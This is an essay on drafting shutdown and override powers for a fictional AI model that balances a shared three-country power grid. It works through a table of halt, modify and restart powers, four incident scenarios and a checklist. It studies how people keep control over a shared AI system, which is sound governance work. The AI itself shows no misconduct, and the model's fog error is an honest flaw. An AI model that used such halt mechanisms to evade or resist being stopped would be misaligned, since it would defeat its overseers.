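The fictional system, the *balancer*, sends instructions every five minutes to power stations, batteries and cross-border lines so that supply matches demand. The three states share one trained model, but each national control room runs its own copy, so a state can switch off its copy without stopping the others. In June 2026, Anthropic couldn't switch off access for foreign users without also stopping it for others.

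Five bodies can halt the whole system: the three national grid operators, a joint centre that trains the model, and an inspectorate that tests the model with the inspectorate's own meters. A standing panel of three people from other countries reviews disputed halts. The panel has one advantage over most reviewers of AI, because a grid's frequency indicates its condition. European grids run at 50 cycles a second, and the frequency drops when demand exceeds supply.

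| Power | Holder | Trigger | Time limit | Notice | Reviewer | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depart once | Duty engineer | Instruction would breach a published safety limit, or two meters disagree | One instruction | Shared log, at once | Joint centre, monthly | Engineer's own setting |
| Halt locally | Site operator or national grid operator | Repeated departures, or harm near the site | 6 hours, and 24 in any month | Joint centre, within 15 minutes | National regulator | Site follows a fixed schedule |
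| Halt nationally | National grid operator or joint centre | Frequency or line loading outside published limits, or a suspicion stated in writing | 24 hours, and 48 in any month | All control rooms, within 5 minutes | Panel, within 20 hours | Staff balance by hand; cross-border flows stay on schedule; meter data still shared |
| Halt everywhere | Any two of the five holders | Same fault in two states, or a danger one state can't contain | 72 hours; three of five can extend to 30 days | All control rooms, at once | Panel, within 48 hours | Staff in all three states balance by hand |
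| Modify | Joint centre; all three governments for safety limits | A tested proposal | Permanent, with a review after six months | 30 days ahead | The three national regulators, jointly | Previous version, kept ready |
| Restart | Whoever ordered the halt; four of five after a halt everywhere | The condition written in the halt order | Decision within 24 hours of meeting it | All control rooms, an hour ahead | Panel | System stays off |

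Any request to halt passes to the next level if the holder refuses it or doesn't answer within an hour.

The duty engineer holds the power of *departing once* because delay does the most harm there. Similarly, a draft method for south-eastern Europe gives grid operators a separate route for cases where the standard regional process won't work. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, held a consultation on the draft. The safety limits are public, and only the governments can change them, as with Lake Ontario's trigger levels. The joint centre learns from the monthly review which instructions engineers keep overruling. The ETIAS screening rules also need a count of overruled instructions.

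The site operator can order a *local halt* quickly, and the national operator can order one if the site operator has been captured. The six-hour limit comes from the EES, and the monthly cap closes the loophole in the EES that allows repeated pauses. The centre must be notified within 15 minutes so that it learns of a halt before the halt ends. The harm mostly stays in one country, so the subsidiarity test points to that country's regulator as reviewer. The fixed schedule limits the disruption caused by a halt.

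A *national halt* affects neighbouring countries, so outsiders must review it and rule before it expires. Reviewers under the AI Act have no such deadline. The joint centre is the second holder of the power for the same reason as before. Whoever holds the power may act on a suspicion, as under the WTO's rule on provisional measures. India's suspension of the Indus treaty is why the schedule and the data must keep going.

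Two votes out of five are enough to *halt everywhere* because that rule had the lowest expected loss in the earlier calculation. Extending the halt takes a third vote because longer halts do more harm.

*Modification* goes to the joint centre, which sees all three grids. The national regulators review it together, much as the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/944* (2019) has regional regulators jointly approve a coordination centre's creation and costs. The allocation includes a review after six months because Lake Ontario's managers kept departing from a formula that nobody had updated.

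A *restart* needs the agreement of whoever ordered the halt, since a captured site operator could otherwise switch the system back on. Restarting after a halt everywhere takes four votes rather than five, so that no state has a lasting veto. The June withdrawal of Anthropic's models had no written condition for a restart.

### A faulty sensor in Birch

At 14:00 a sensor on a line in Birch starts reading a third too high. The balancer treats the line as overloaded, tells a nearby gas plant to cut its output by 150 megawatts, and replaces that output with more expensive power from Alder.

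At 14:05 the duty engineer checks the meter at the other end of the line, which reads normally, so she keeps the plant running and logs her departure from the instruction. The same instruction arrives at 14:10 and 14:15. Refusing it every five minutes would take up her whole afternoon, so at 14:20 she takes the plant out of the balancer's control, and she tells the joint centre at 14:30. A technician replaces the sensor at 17:30. The two meters now agree, which meets her written condition for restarting, and she restarts at 17:45 with more than two hours to spare.

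If Alder's power costs €40 more per megawatt-hour, she has saved about €22,000, which is useful but hardly enough to justify calling five holders together.

She could also have corrected the reading by hand and told nobody. This would have fixed the afternoon's problem, but the joint centre would not have learned that sensors of the same make might be failing in Cedar. Such repairs also hid problems at Europe's coordination centres, which build shared models of the grid from data that each operator supplies. Until September 2024, their staff intervened manually when the data were poor. ACER reports that Coreso published 96% of the day-ahead models due from it in 2023 but 56% in 2024, mainly because of IT faults and the end of these manual repairs.

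### A battery company in Cedar that will not stop

The balancer has learned to correct small errors cheaply by rapidly switching a battery park in Cedar between charging and discharging. The company that owns the battery earns €4,000 an hour from this. The resulting voltage swings are damaging the pumps at a waterworks next door.

At 09:00 the waterworks asks the company to halt. At 09:50 the company refuses, saying its battery is within its limits. This may well be true, and the company has no reason to look further. The request passes to Cedar's grid operator, which checks the voltage readings and halts the site at 10:30. The company can't restart it without the grid operator's agreement.

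The table works here, but it takes an hour and a half. If the grid operator had also stalled for its full hour, the request would have reached the joint centre only at 10:50. That delay is acceptable for damaged pumps but not for a hospital losing power, so the treaty should let anyone who reports a danger to life contact all levels at once.

The procedure also depends on the waterworks knowing that it can request a halt, and this right is much less visible than the stop button at Davis station. The grid operator should send the instructions for requesting a halt to every large customer near a site that the balancer controls.

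### Alder halts its part to gain leverage

Alder has most of the region's dams and sends Birch 600 megawatts on winter evenings. At 17:00 one day in January, during a dispute over fishing rights, Alder's government tells its grid operator to halt the balancer across the country. The table gives the operator the authority to do this, but the operator is unlikely to defy its government.

At 17:05 the other control rooms receive notice of a suspected security flaw, without details. The table requires only a suspicion, so the halt stands for now. Birch still receives its 600 megawatts because the cross-border flows stay on schedule. But Birch and Cedar lose the balancer's fine adjustment of flows to and from Alder, which costs each of them an extra €5,000 an hour.

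Birch complains at 18:00, and the panel asks Alder for its logs. At 13:00 the next day the panel finds nothing in them to support the suspicion and tells Alder to restart. Alder ignores the ruling, and at 17:00 the halt expires. By then Alder's neighbours have lost a total of €240,000. Alder has 24 hours of its monthly allowance left, so it could do this only once more before the cap applies.

The fallback protects Birch far more than the panel does. If the halt had also stopped Alder's exports, Birch would have lost 600 megawatts with only 400 in reserve. It would have had to cut off customers using 200 megawatts, equivalent to about 130,000 homes at 1.5 kilowatts each, which would have given Alder its leverage within minutes.

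No clause can physically prevent Alder from disconnecting the cross-border lines, but doing so would openly break the treaty, and Alder could no longer present it as a safety measure. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2019/941 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) similarly states that grid operating rules should continue to apply "even in electricity crises". It also calls on member states to cooperate "in a spirit of solidarity", though solidarity is likely to be the first thing lost in a dispute like this one.

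### A defect in all three states

The shared model has a flaw that nobody noticed in testing. In freezing fog it doesn't account for ice on wind turbines, so it overestimates how much power they can produce.

- 03:00: Fog covers the region. Engineers in Cedar start overruling the balancer, which is counting on 500 megawatts of wind power that isn't there.
- 03:30: The shared log shows engineers in Birch doing the same. Cedar's grid operator votes to halt the balancer everywhere.
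- 03:40: Birch's operator agrees. The balancer stops in all three states, and staff begin balancing by hand.
- 06:30: People wake up, demand rises and the reserves run out.

Two holders independently spot the fault from their own turbines and act within 40 minutes. The halt goes well, but the fallback causes problems.

Staff who balance the system by hand can misjudge supply by up to 600 megawatts. Each state keeps 400 megawatts in reserve and plans to borrow the other 200 from its neighbours. This worked when each state rehearsed it alone, but the fog makes all three misjudge in the same direction at once, so none has spare power to lend. Together they need 1,800 megawatts and have 1,200, so they cut off 600 megawatts of customers, or about 400,000 homes.

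The first draft fails again the next evening. The joint centre has corrected the model, but the draft requires it to give 30 days' notice of any modification. The states can either balance the system by hand for a month or ignore the treaty.

Suppose they ignore it. The 72-hour limit runs out at 03:40 on the fourth day, and the holders vote. Cedar, the joint centre and the inspectorate vote to restart, one short of the four votes required. Alder and Birch vote to extend the halt, which requires three votes. Neither proposal passes, so under the first draft the halt has ended but the system still may not run.

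| Entry | First draft | Amended |
|---|---|---|
| Halt everywhere: fallback | Staff in all three states balance by hand | A simple controller takes over within a minute, and staff supervise it |
| Modify: notice | 30 days | 30 days, or 24 hours for a correction needed for a restart, which lapses after 60 days unless the regulators approve it |
| Restart: if neither side has enough votes | Nothing | The panel's chair, or a named deputy, decides within 12 hours, and the simple controller runs until then |

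The simple controller reacts only to measured frequency and output. It makes no forecasts, so it can't repeat the model's mistake about ice, as an earlier version of the model might. If the controller's error in estimating supply is at most 350 megawatts in each state, the three states together need at most 1,050 megawatts to cover it, and they have enough. The controller will waste some fuel, and the states have to keep it running in the background at all times, but both drawbacks are small compared with 400,000 homes without power.

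Coreso and TSCNET use a similarly crude fallback for the region from France to Romania. If their day-ahead calculation fails, they may estimate the missing capacity from the hours on either side for up to two hours in a row. After that, they use a default based on the long-term capacity operators have already allocated. The limit is sensible because conditions can change a lot in three hours. They needed one of these methods in only 0.27% of cases in 2025.

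I expect a fifth incident would expose another gap in the table. The entries behind all three flaws looked reasonable individually, and the flaws appeared only when someone traced a single incident through several rows. Drafters can run this test in an afternoon, before anybody signs.

### A checklist for a halt clause

These five checks apply to any system that several states share. Each comes with a sign that the arrangement is failing.

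1. *Holders rehearse halts, and rehearse them together.* A bad sign is that every drill so far has involved one site or one state, as in the fog case. Another is that the people now on duty have never taken part in one.

2. *Every holder can read the logs.* Late reports are the sign to look for. Of four grid incidents notified to Coreso and TSCNET in 2024, one notice came 42 days late, according to ACER. A log with no departures in it is also suspicious, because it may mean that staff are correcting faults without recording them.

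3. *Someone has tested the fallback recently.* It may be failing if nobody has used it for a year, or if they use it constantly. On Italy's northern borders, the day-ahead calculation produced no usable result in 15.7% of cases in 2025, and more than half of those failures came from IT faults at the centre. The fallback there gets plenty of practice, but the main system needs repair. The Baltic coordination centre had the opposite problem in 2024. A shared tool for planning maintenance was down for about two weeks, and there was no fallback procedure.

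4. *Every temporary power or arrangement has an expiry date that people respect.* The sign of failure is a date that keeps moving, or a power that people go on using after it lapses, as nine countries did with the EES. ACER gives an example of the first. A 2020 decision scheduled a full system of coordinated security checks from France to Romania for mid-2025. The current estimate is 2029 or 2030 at the earliest, and the centres are still using the interim process.

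5. *The clause names someone who decides in a deadlock.* It is failing if that post is vacant, or if the decision goes back to the people who couldn't agree. EU law comes close to the second when a coordination centre may have broken its obligations. ACER's *Recommendation No 02/2026* (2026) explains that the national regulators concerned have four months to decide, and must be unanimous. The question can then go to ACER, but only the regulator in the country where the centre is based can impose a penalty. ACER proposes that it should be able to impose one itself if that regulator asks. This would speed up cases in which the regulator wants to act, but a regulator that wanted to protect its local centre would simply not ask.
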